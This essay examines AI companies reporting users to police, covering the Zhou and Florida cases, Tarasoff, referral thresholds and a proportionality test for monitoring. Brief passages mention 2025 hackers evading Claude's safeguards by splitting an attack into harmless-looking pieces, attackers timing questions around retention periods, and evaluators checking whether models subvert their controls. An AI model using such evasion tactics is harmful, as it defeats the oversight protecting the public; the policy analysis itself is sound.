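Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs in Florida, wrote to ChatGPT about his former girlfriend for about two months in spring 2026. Investigators said he described plans to kidnap, rape and kill her and then shoot himself, named weapons he claimed to have bought, and gave details of her schedule. OpenAI reported him to the FBI as an emergency. The FBI passed the records to the county sheriff about six days before deputies arrested him on May 29, according to *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026) by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

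*Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports from court records that detectives compared the chats with anonymous messages the woman had saved and found details that only Zhou would have known. On August 13, Zhou pleaded guilty to making written threats, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge withheld adjudication, so Zhou has no formal conviction, although CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* called him convicted. He received eight years of probation, the first two with an ankle monitor, and may not contact the woman or own a gun.

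This is the strongest public case for referrals, because the police had evidence from outside the chats. Zhou's plea establishes that he threatened and stalked her, but not whether he would have killed her. His lawyer said he owned no guns and had gone through a mental health episode. He had also been harassing her directly, so she could have led the police to him without OpenAI's help. The chats added the details of the plan, which made the threat look much more serious.

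The sheriff's office spent several days checking the report before the arrest, even though OpenAI had treated the matter as an emergency. Some cases treated as imminent may therefore leave time for a second opinion before the police act.

Berrien, relaying a Palm Beach Post report in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*, writes that the logs contained only Zhou's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. A lawyer in Brazil has complained of the same omission. His client, a 36-year-old farmer, is accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry, and the man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. The lawyer denies that his client is guilty. This account of the Brazilian case is third-hand, since Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement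 referrals in Q3 2026*, takes it from a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC.

The chatbot's replies matter because the user's messages can be misleading without them. "I'll wait for her in the car park" is alarming on its own, but less so if ChatGPT had just asked what the villain of a story does next. The replies could also make a case more worrying, if they show that the user kept planning after the model tried to calm him down. A company that reports someone should send the police both sides of the relevant exchange.

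### The Florida "diary"

At 5:10 a.m. on September 26, 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. Early the next morning, she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance and that she had a new gun. These times come from the arrest report, as cited in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026). Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers read them, and the company reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident.

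The sheriff said she later explained that she uses AI like a "diary." On September 30 prosecutors charged her with a felony that carries up to 15 years in prison. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing where a defendant answers the charge, for November 2 (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). The arrest report and the charge are accusations and do not prove that she meant to attack anyone or even that she had a gun.

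Her case is harder than Zhou's. The public accounts mention no messages to the sheriff's office and no other evidence of a plan. But she allegedly named a target and claimed to have a weapon, and a company that ignored this would have trouble defending its decision if she then opened fire. Anthropic's decision to report her was reasonable on those facts. Whether prosecutors should have charged her is a separate question. The police could have checked whether she had a gun and whether she needed help, and stopped there if they found no danger.

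The charge also raises a legal problem. Florida's statute covers a written threat sent in a way that allows another person to view it, which would not normally include a threat in a paper diary. She typed hers to Claude, and people read it because Anthropic's software had flagged it. If a court decides that this satisfies the statute, monitoring will have helped turn a private outburst into a crime. Prosecutors could answer that Anthropic had told her in its policies that others might see what she wrote, but a user who thinks of Claude as a diary has probably not read them.

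### What the published thresholds mean

OpenAI's published standard for reporting users to the police is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It said in 2025 that, to protect users' privacy, it did not report those who were at risk only of harming themselves. Zhou's alleged plan for a murder and suicide shows that the two risks can overlap.

Anthropic has published two different standards for giving users' data to the police. Constantin reports that its privacy policy, in force since September 10, 2026, allows it to give the police personal data when it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. Its narrower policy on government requests makes an exception to the need for legal process when an emergency may lead to imminent physical harm or death and providing the information without delay may avert it. A user's plan to burn down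 an empty warehouse next year might meet the first standard but would not meet the second. Anthropic should say which standard its reviewers apply when they report someone on their own initiative.

"Imminent" is the hardest word in these rules to interpret. Canada's Supreme Court interpreted it in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). A man charged with a violent assault on a prostitute had told a psychiatrist hired by his lawyer that he planned to kidnap and kill other prostitutes. The Court held that public safety can override even a lawyer's duty of secrecy when there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, the risk is of death or serious injury, and the danger is imminent. It added that a danger can be imminent even if the harm is not expected in the next few days, as long as the danger creates a sense of urgency.

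That interpretation suits catastrophic misuse much better than a strict deadline, because someone growing a dangerous virus may be a year from using it. Before reporting a user over this kind of weapon, a company should require strong evidence of a real plan, but not of when the user will carry it out. However, the emergency exception in US law covers only disclosures that can't wait.

### More than 200 referrals

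On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots," and cited two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, where Zhou lived.

Rijo notes that the company didn't say which countries or agencies received the reports, how many involved threats to a particular person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It also didn't give the number of users or conversations that the referrals came from.

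Without such details, readers can't tell whether nearly all 200 users were dangerous or whether the police found nothing in 180 of the cases. OpenAI may not know either, because police have no general duty to tell a company what became of its report. It also can't count the people it should have reported but didn't, except those who commit crimes that make the news.

On its transparency page, OpenAI reports 28 emergency requests from governments and 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, but it gives no count there of the users it reported to the police for planning violence. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to breaking down referrals by country or outcome.

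The most informative numbers would be how many accounts reviewers considered for referral, how many they referred, and how many of those the police judged to be a real threat. Health departments check their reporting systems against similar figures. OpenAI could get the third number by making it a condition of its direct contacts with police forces that each agency sends back a one-line result.

The publicly known referrals involve serious threats to a former girlfriend, a child and police officers. None concerns catastrophic misuse, so the danger of a biological weapon can't justify the searches that led to them.

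### The therapist's duty in *Tarasoff*

Psychotherapists faced the same choice long before AI companies did. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff, who was in Brazil for the summer. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him for psychiatric care. Officers questioned Poddar, thought he was rational, and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further steps to commit him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

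Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that when a therapist determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect that person. This duty is still often called a "duty to warn", after an earlier ruling in the case, but it is broader than that. Depending on the circumstances, a therapist might warn the victim, call the police or take some other step.

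The psychologist reported Poddar to the police and this did not save Tarasoff, yet the case is often cited as an argument for reporting dangerous people to the police. The therapists did not warn Tarasoff herself, who could have locked her door or stayed away. AI companies have apparently given little thought to warning potential victims directly, perhaps because they often can't identify them. In Zhou's case, the police were better placed to give a warning because they already had the woman's saved messages.

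The court majority relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient. It accepted that therapists cannot predict violence reliably, but thought that the lives warnings might save justified the risk of unnecessary ones. Justice William Clark dissented. He argued that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, and that therapists would protect themselves by committing too many people to hospital. He thought more people might die as a result than if therapists kept their patients' secrets.

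Most American states now have some version of the duty, and others permit a warning but do not require one. California later narrowed therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

### Whether the duty saved lives

The economist Griffin Edwards tested Clark's prediction in 2014. States adopted these laws at different times, so Edwards could compare how homicide rates changed in states with and without a mandatory duty. Homicides rose by about 5 percent where the duty was mandatory. Edwards suggests that patients told their therapists less or that therapists avoided dangerous patients.

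The result fits Clark's argument, but it is surprisingly large. People in therapy presumably commit only a small share of homicides, so a law affecting only them would have to make them far more dangerous to raise the total by 5 percent. Other changes in the same states may explain part of the increase. The study gives more reason to doubt that a duty to report must save lives than to accept any particular estimate of deaths.

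Surveys of therapists are less alarming. In one published in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1978, some California therapists said their patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence after the ruling, though the survey did not ask the patients themselves. In 1996 Renée Binder and Dale McNiel surveyed trainee psychiatrists in San Francisco, about half of whom had given a warning. Intended victims often already knew about the threat. When trainees had discussed the warning with the patient, the warning usually did little damage to the treatment and sometimes helped.

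Chatbot companies differ from therapists in ways that weigh both for and against reporting users. A therapist has met the patient, knows the history and can do more than file a report, such as offer extra sessions or arrange a hospital bed. A reviewer at OpenAI has only text and can't ask what the user meant. Deterring people from confiding in ChatGPT may do less harm than deterring them from confiding in a therapist, since they would lose something of less certain value than treatment. But some people may mention violence only to a chatbot, and OpenAI now trains its models to calm such users down and point them to local help. Fear of being reported could drive those users away from that help.

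Binder and McNiel's finding suggests that a company could improve its process by telling the user that it is worried and what it may do next, where this would not endanger anyone. Many angry people would explain themselves, or stop. Warning someone like Zhou in advance would be reckless, but a company can still tell most users after reporting them. Under Canada's private-sector privacy law, an organization that discloses someone's information because of an emergency that threatens life, health or security must already tell that person in writing without delay.

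### Laws and lawsuits

OpenAI set its own policy on when to report users to the police, and Canadian politicians want to set the rule by law. Bill C-34 is the federal proposal, and British Columbia has asked for a change to the Criminal Code, which only the federal parliament can amend. Giansante argues for an enforceable duty to report. Banks have to report suspicious transactions and health professionals have to report some dangerous patients, so she argues that AI companies should not set their own standard either. She thinks companies that face no penalty for getting it wrong will tend to do nothing.

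A legal duty to report would change the incentive, but it could lead companies to report too much. Banks, casinos and other American businesses that must report suspicious financial activity can be penalized for failing to report, but not for reporting unnecessarily in good faith. Together they filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. To keep AI companies from over-reporting, a criminal offense should apply only if a trained reviewer concluded that a user was planning serious violence and the company then deliberately kept silent. Based on the public facts, OpenAI would not have been guilty of that offense in June 2025, because it concluded that the user was not planning serious violence.

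A duty like this would not help if a company set its standard for referral too high. Regulators could deal with that by setting the standard themselves and checking a sample of the cases that companies decided not to refer. An inspector who read 50 such cases a year would have a good chance of finding a systematic error before it led to deaths, and the company would have no reason to send the police too many reports.

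Families of people shot at Tumbler Ridge have sued OpenAI, claiming that it should have reported the account. In American law, people usually have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's violence unless they have a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. The plaintiffs can use *Tarasoff* to argue for an exception, because OpenAI had read the messages, considered the danger and decided how to respond, and so knew more about the shooter than an ordinary business knows about a customer. OpenAI can reply that it was not treating the shooter, and that a company with hundreds of millions of users can't owe a therapist's duty of care to each of them and to everyone they might hurt.

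The plaintiffs would also have to prove that a report would probably have prevented the shooting. The earlier police visits make this difficult, although evidence of a plan might have persuaded officers to do more.

The scope of liability could affect every user's privacy. If companies are liable for every danger they could have found, they have a reason to search every conversation for signs of violence and keep the results for years. Making them liable only for dangers their staff have seen gives them a reason to look at less, which is much better for privacy, provided that some other law discourages them from deliberately avoiding evidence of danger.

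### A narrow or a broad threshold

Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts whose users have written about hurting people, and ten of those users will later attack someone. These figures are invented, since no company has published real ones. A narrow rule for reporting users to the police requires a specific plan, while a broad one requires only a serious sign of violent intent that the reviewer can't explain away.

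| Rule | Users referred | Attackers referred | Attackers missed | Others referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 200 | 4 | 6 | 196 |
| Broad | 3,000 | 8 | 2 | 2,992 |

The broad rule finds four more attackers, but it also sends the police to about 2,800 more people who would never have hurt anyone, or roughly 700 for each extra attacker. Some people would accept this to prevent a school shooting, but a referral doesn't guarantee that the police will stop an attack. A police force that receives 15 times as many reports will also spend less time on each. As a result, officers might even miss an attacker they would have caught under the narrow rule.

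The table also assumes that users keep writing as before. If half of the ten attackers stopped mentioning their plans after hearing about the broad rule, that rule would find about four of them, the same number as the narrow rule. Users who were never dangerous would go silent too. Some attackers would surely also talk less under a narrow rule, but fewer people would hear that the police had visited a friend.

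Van Rootselaar's case supports a somewhat broader reporting rule than OpenAI had in 2025. It only weakly supports a very broad one, because people now judge the case knowing how it ended, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar users never became violent. The company's revised criteria seem a sensible compromise, since people rarely state a target, a weapon and a date in one place. Reviewers should still look for signs beyond angry words, such as preparation, a specific target or repeated returns to the same plan.

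If a company can take steps short of a police report, less depends on where it sets the threshold for reporting. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. Van Rootselaar may still have been 17 when OpenAI banned her, so an alert might have helped if a parent had linked their accounts. But an alert could also endanger a child whose parent is violent.

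### Sending some reports to someone else

Many of the users in the last column of that table need to talk to a nurse more than to a police officer. Canadian officials and OpenAI have reportedly discussed a protocol under which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. This would take part of the decision away from the company, as Eby asked, and a clinician is better than a content reviewer at telling a plan from a fantasy.

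Other fields already use intermediaries. Canadian banks send suspicious transaction reports to FINTRAC, a financial intelligence agency, which passes information to the police only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the information would be relevant to an investigation. In Britain, police officers and psychiatric staff at the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre assess people who send threatening or obsessive messages to public figures. More than half of the first 100 people the centre referred to health services were admitted to hospital. Many of them had serious, untreated mental illnesses that were noticed partly because of their messages.

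Reporting through an intermediary takes time, so a user who writes that he is driving to a school with a rifle should be reported directly to the police. An intermediary also gives more strangers access to private conversations, including those of people who turn out to be harmless. If it keeps every report it receives, it will build a national register of people who once sounded dangerous. It should therefore receive only the relevant exchanges, learn the user's name only if it decides to act, and delete the cases it clears.

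Local police don't have the expertise to judge whether a suspect's order for laboratory equipment fits a vaccine or a pathogen. The FBI has specialists in weapons of mass destruction in its field offices, and American companies can send suspected weapons projects to them. In other countries, a company might have to find out which authority handles these cases while the user carries on working, so governments should name one in advance. When there is time, a scientific panel could read the flagged exchange first, which would clear many legitimate biologists before law enforcement learned their names.

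## A proportionality test for monitoring AI use

A developer can use the five questions below to test a monitoring measure before applying it to anyone's conversations. Four are the legal questions about aim, effectiveness, necessity and balance, and the fifth comes from the public health rule that officials must justify a measure to the people it affects. This combination is new, and no court, regulator or company has adopted it. The test applies to one measure and one kind of misuse at a time, because a good reason to search for weapon builders doesn't justify a search for scams.

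### The five questions

1. Is the misuse on a short public list? The developer fails if it searches for anything the list does not name, or if the list ends with a phrase like "and other harmful activity." The evidence is the list itself, with a definition of each entry and the date the developer added it.
2. Does this measure find the misuse? The developer fails if it has never tried the measure on realistic attempts, or if the measure misses most of them. It needs detection rates from such trials and a record of any real cases the measure uncovered.
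3. Would a less intrusive measure find nearly as much? The developer fails if a milder measure catches, say, nine tenths as many attempts. It needs results for both measures on the same attempts.
4. Do the expected benefits outweigh the burden on everyone watched? The developer fails if it can't say how many innocent people the measure affects, or if the number exceeds a limit it set in advance. It needs counts of the conversations that employees opened and the users it wrongly suspended or reported, and an estimate of how many lawful questions people stopped asking.
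5. Can outsiders check the answers? The developer fails if all the evidence comes from its own staff, or if outsiders need its permission to publish criticism. It needs a named auditor with published terms of access.

One failure rules the measure out until the developer fixes the problem, however well the measure does on the other questions.

Confirmed attempts at catastrophic misuse are too rare to provide enough evidence on the second and third questions, but simulated attacks could provide more. Outside testers would open ordinary accounts and act out an attack over several weeks without telling the safety team. If the measure misses all of 20 such attempts, its true detection rate for these attacks is very probably below 15 percent. If it catches 15, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent. A trial of this size is therefore enough to identify a useless measure,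 but too small to show which of two good measures is better. Testers may also be less patient than a real attacker with a year to prepare.

The same trial can compare 30-day storage with checks of single requests. If storage catches 16 of the 20 attacks and the checks catch 15, storage adds almost nothing. If the checks catch only six, the developer has a strong argument for storage.

No experiment can settle the fourth question. In the earlier example with two automated checks and ten harmful items in a million, reviewers would read about 60 innocent conversations for each harmful one. Many people would accept that to find someone who wants help with a pathogen, but few would accept 60 police visits to innocent users. Others would object even to the 60 readings, and no measurement would show that they are wrong. The developer should still write down its limit before it sees the results,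 because otherwise it could raise the limit to fit them.

### Five designs compared

The table assumes the developer wants to find people who seek help with mass-casualty weapons or infrastructure attacks that could endanger many lives.

| Design | Public list | Finds the misuse | No milder equivalent | Benefit exceeds burden | Outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks, nothing stored | Can pass | Single dangerous requests only | Passes | Passes if a flag only blocks an answer | Partly |
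| Aggregate analysis only | Can pass | Groups and trends, rarely a lone attacker | Passes | Passes | Mostly |
| 30-day retention, human review of flags | Can pass | Attacks spread over days or weeks | Fails for vetted businesses | Arguable for the most capable models | Not yet |
| The same under customer custody | Can pass | Similar, unless the customer is the attacker | Passes for vetted businesses | Probably passes | Partly |
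| Indefinite retention, referral for any suspected crime | Fails | Unknown | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Automated checks that store nothing are the easiest to justify, since a mistake usually deprives someone of only one answer. But they are hard to audit. If a classifier wrongly blocks a thousand nurses and the developer keeps no record, nobody can count them afterward. The developer can reduce this problem by keeping a daily total of flags without any text, and by letting outsiders test the classifier on large sets of harmless questions.

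Aggregate analysis also requires storing conversations long enough for software to group them. A promise of "aggregate analysis only" therefore has to include a deletion date as well as a ban on opening individual conversations. Under that ban, the developer can learn what misuse looks like and improve its classifiers, but it can't stop the person responsible.

The best real case, the 2025 espionage campaign, supports thirty-day retention because linked records revealed what single exchanges had hidden. Anthropic expected its rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention," according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, but that doesn't make the rule disproportionate. Anthropic has more difficulty with the third question. It now lets businesses keep the text themselves, so it can hardly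 argue that it needs to hold a vetted bank's conversations. Its argument is stronger for consumers, who don't have that alternative yet.

Under customer custody, the customer holds the case while the vendor holds the alert, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told CBINEWS. A trial could measure how well customers investigate. For example, a bank could let testers pose as dishonest employees, and the developer could count how many of the resulting alerts the bank's staff recognized as serious.

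The last design fails the first question, because "any suspected crime" is not a short list. It could cover a user who mentions buying cannabis or working without a permit. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced such a policy. Even with a short list, indefinite retention would fail the third question unless the developer could show that very old conversations often matter. Supporters could argue that nobody knows in advance which conversation will turn out to be evidence and that some attackers plan for years, but a developer can get much of the benefit of indefinite retention by preserving an account's records once a reviewer has found serious evidence against it. American law already lets investigators require a provider to preserve particular records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a warrant.

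### A virologist whose questions look dangerous

Suppose a university virologist studies how bird flu evades the immune system to design a better vaccine. She asks a chatbot about mutations, and a classifier for biological weapons flags her twelve times in three weeks.

Biological weapons belong on any sensible list of catastrophic misuses, but the virologist's twelve flags are very weak evidence that she is dangerous. Suppose the classifier flags 90 percent of people who want help with a biological weapon, 50 percent of innocent virologists and 0.05 percent of other innocent users. Suppose also that one in 100,000 people is dangerous, both among virologists and among other users. A flag then raises the chance that an ordinary user is dangerous to about 1.8 percent, but raises the chance for a virologist to only 1.8 in 100,000. Her other eleven flags add almost no evidence because they have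 the same innocent cause as the first.

A rule that suspends users after a fixed number of flags would therefore fail the fourth question for a virologist. A reviewer should look for evidence other than the subject of her work, such as an attempt to hide an experiment from the university's biosafety committee or to avoid a DNA supplier's screening. If the reviewer finds none, the developer should clear her and record why, so that similar questions from her don't lead to another reviewer reading her research.

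Verification could spare her most of this. The university would confirm her identity and project once, and the developer would then apply settings suited to biologists. But she would lose her anonymity, and a capable scientist without a well-known employer might not pass verification.

Verified scientists can also be dangerous. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Ivins died before trial, and a National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. But if the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed almost any credential check.

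People guided by that case will want reviewers to keep reading verified scientists' flagged chats, because insiders have skills that amateurs lack. Others will reply that interrupting thousands of biologists delays vaccines, and that delay also kills people. The objection seems stronger for questions about how existing viruses behave, but the argument for review seems stronger for work that would make a virus spread more easily between people. A developer could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, but biologists should help draw it.

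### Four accounts and no alarming message

OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that checking exchanges one at a time can miss. Suppose four consumer accounts open in the same week from the same internet address. One user asks which control software a regional power company runs. Another wants a maintenance manual translated, and a third drafts a friendly email to one of the company's contractors. The fourth asks how long hospitals can operate on backup generators. No single message would worry a reviewer. Together they could be preparation for an attack on the grid, but they could also be a group project by four engineering students.

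Automated checks without storage would miss this pattern, and aggregate analysis would probably discard a cluster of four. Retention with linked records could find it, along with many coincidences. If the software checks for such patterns around 10,000 power and water companies, and innocent users produce a similar combination of questions about each company an average of once every thousand weeks, reviewers would get about ten false alarms a week. That is more than 500 a year, perhaps with no real attacks. The shared address makes coincidence less likely, although everyone on a university campus may share one.

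The developer can start with steps that expose nobody. Software can check whether the address belongs to a school or a large office. If it doesn't, a reviewer can read only the four exchanges, with the account details hidden. If the email turns out to impersonate one of the contractor's suppliers, the reviewer has a good reason to read more. If the evidence stays ambiguous, the developer can keep monitoring with software until the storage period ends and then let the records expire.

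Some people would object to a person reading even those four exchanges. None of the users wrote anything suspicious, and Germany's Constitutional Court required facts that point to a concrete danger before police could compare millions of people's records. By that standard, a coincidence of topics isn't enough to justify review. Someone more worried about a blackout would reply that the hackers of 2025 got past Claude's safeguards by dividing their work into harmless-looking pieces, so a rule that requires one alarming message before review would be easy for attackers to evade. The two sides can agree on every fact and still disagree about how badly it wrongs innocent people when a stranger reads their words and they never find out.

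This case is harder when customers hold their own records. If the four accounts belonged to four businesses, each business would hold one harmless exchange. OpenAI might connect the alerts, but nobody could read all four exchanges together unless every business cooperated. An attacker who split the work between two developers would be even harder to detect.

### Legislatures and ethics committees

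A legislature can repeal the laws a health department works under or refuse to fund it. The department also has to defend its list of reportable diseases in public, and New York twice nearly failed to defend its tuberculosis rule.

Ethics committees have a limited role in overseeing public health surveillance. In the United States, they review research on human subjects, including some research that uses surveillance records. But the federal research rules exclude surveillance that a public health authority conducts or orders, so committees normally don't review routine disease reporting. The main checks on that reporting are therefore political and legal, and they can be slow.

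No legislature oversees an AI developer's monitoring program in the same sense. Large customers can pressure the developer, as they did over Anthropic's 30-day rule, but consumers have much less influence. A developer that wants to pass the fifth question has to set up most of the outside checks itself.

### What developers have adopted

| Safeguard | Adopted so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens a conversation stored under its 30-day rule | No outside inspector for consumers' chats |
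| Outside audits | OpenAI admitted four groups of assessors in November 2026 | Little sign that they will examine how OpenAI monitors users |
| Transparency reports | Both companies publish some counts, and OpenAI has promised a safety report | No published accuracy of flags |
| Notice | Both tell users in general terms that they monitor | Users whom a reviewer clears apparently aren't told |
| Appeals | Both hear appeals against bans | The company decides its own appeals |
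| Expiry dates | Many stored records have one | The monitoring rules themselves do not |

An outside auditor could check Anthropic's access log with little further intrusion by examining the stated reasons for a random sample of entries. If the auditor found no improper access in 300 entries, the true share of improper access would very probably be below 1 percent. The auditor would have to open a conversation only if the stated reason looked doubtful, or if the conversation was part of a smaller sample used to check that the reasons were true.

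OpenAI's outside assessors come from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will independently evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Those monitoring systems may mostly track the models rather than the users. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them. That assignment gives the team no reason to count how many legitimate users, such as virologists, OpenAI wrongly flagged.

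The assessors' access has also drawn criticism. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge, which followed a similar one by Anthropic. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can learn what the assessors were not allowed to see. The same term would be very useful in an audit of user monitoring.

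Transparency reports are most informative when they include outcomes. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 government requests for conversation content received in the second half of 2025, but only one of ten emergency requests. Readers can't tell why the other requests were unsuccessful, but they can see that OpenAI did not automatically hand over data. OpenAI publishes nothing comparable about its own flags.

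OpenAI's Community Safety Report could fill that gap. The first edition, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect and investigate violence and other threats to public safety, with anonymized examples. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing the number of accounts it bans or chats it ends automatically. It has promised "meaningful findings," but it will decide which findings qualify. In the spring, Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* had criticized OpenAI for saying little about how its system for preventing violence worked. The most useful addition to the report would be the number of flags people reviewed for each kind of misuse and the number of those they upheld. Dividing the second number by the first would give a rough positive predictive value, which outsiders can't calculate today.

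Users who did nothing wrong get the least notice that their chats were read. OpenAI tells users when it bans them, but a user whose chat a reviewer read and cleared probably never finds out and has no decision to appeal. American wiretap law offers a model. A judge must normally arrange for the people named in a wiretap order to be told about it within 90 days after it ends, but can postpone this for good reason. A developer could likewise wait 90 days and then tell cleared users that someone had read part of a chat. The message would upset some users, and a few might stop asking lawful questions, but it would give people their only realistic chance to complain. A developer could therefore at least let users choose whether to receive such notices.

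### Proposals for outside oversight

Few published proposals deal specifically with overseeing searches for catastrophic misuse. De Mello Barreto's limits on automated scans and the Canadian idea of an expert panel for referrals cover parts of the problem, and more general proposals cover other parts.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that users deserve, at minimum, a clear answer about where a company stores their data, how long it keeps the data and what it will do with it. These are good questions for a short notice that people might read, but the notice should also say who outside the company can verify the answers.

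Civil society groups and academics first published the Santa Clara Principles in 2018 for social media moderation. Under the original version, companies should publish how many posts and accounts they remove, tell affected users why, and offer a real appeal. All three requirements would also apply to account bans for AI misuse. They would help less with silent review, because the principles cover what a company does to posts and accounts rather than what its employees read.

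OpenAI has begun to test the kind of auditable technical guarantee that Tetali recommends. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes a pilot, announced on November 25, that lets a small group of business customers have OpenAI's models process their data on secure hardware with remote attestation. Attestation answers only part of the fifth question, because it can't show whether a classifier flags the right people.

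### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Developers can object that every published detail helps someone evade detection, and they are right about some details. If a company published its detection rate for each type of weapon, attackers would learn which types it was least likely to catch. Even the length of a storage period can help them. If a company deleted records after 30 days, an attacker could wait 31 days between questions so that no two were on record at the same time.

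But a developer can keep such details secret and still tell users its rules. It can publish totals after a six-month delay, and give the detection rates to an auditor who reports only whether they met a standard the developer set in advance. Publicity may also deter some attackers, which secret monitoring can't do.

A U.S. example suggests that outsiders can judge a secret program without exposing it. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could see classified files, examined the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The board could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. In a second 2014 report, the board found that another program,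 aimed at foreigners abroad, had been valuable. A review body that can reach either conclusion is much more useful than one that always approves, and the board reached both without publishing the agency's methods.

### Whether a company can judge its own case

The test requires a developer to judge whether its own evidence is good enough, even though the developer has commercial reasons to monitor too much or too little. If the developer answers all five questions by itself, the resulting document is useful internally, but gives users little reason to trust it.

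An auditor whom the company hires and can replace is only somewhat better. Meta has tried a more independent arrangement for social media. It funds its Oversight Board through a trust and has agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts, although it can reject the board's policy advice. A similar board could hear appeals from users banned by an AI developer. It would probably be too slow for most of them, since Meta's board decides only a tiny fraction of the cases users submit. It would be most useful if it chose cases that reveal a recurring mistake, such as the treatment of virologists.

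A public body would have more authority and would not depend on the company's money. But a government overseer might want more surveillance, and could press a developer to add political subjects to the list. It should therefore be able to audit and to stop a search, but not to order one or to see users' names.

Public bodies can also lose their independence. In January 2025 President Donald Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without a quorum. The programs it had supervised continued. An expiry date on the monitoring rule would reduce this danger. If a developer's authority to store and search conversations lapsed each year unless an independent auditor renewed it, monitoring would stop when the audits stopped. Someone who fears an attack more than surveillance might prefer that monitoring continue by default, perhaps for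 a grace period of a few months, so that a vacancy on a board didn't stop weapons searches.
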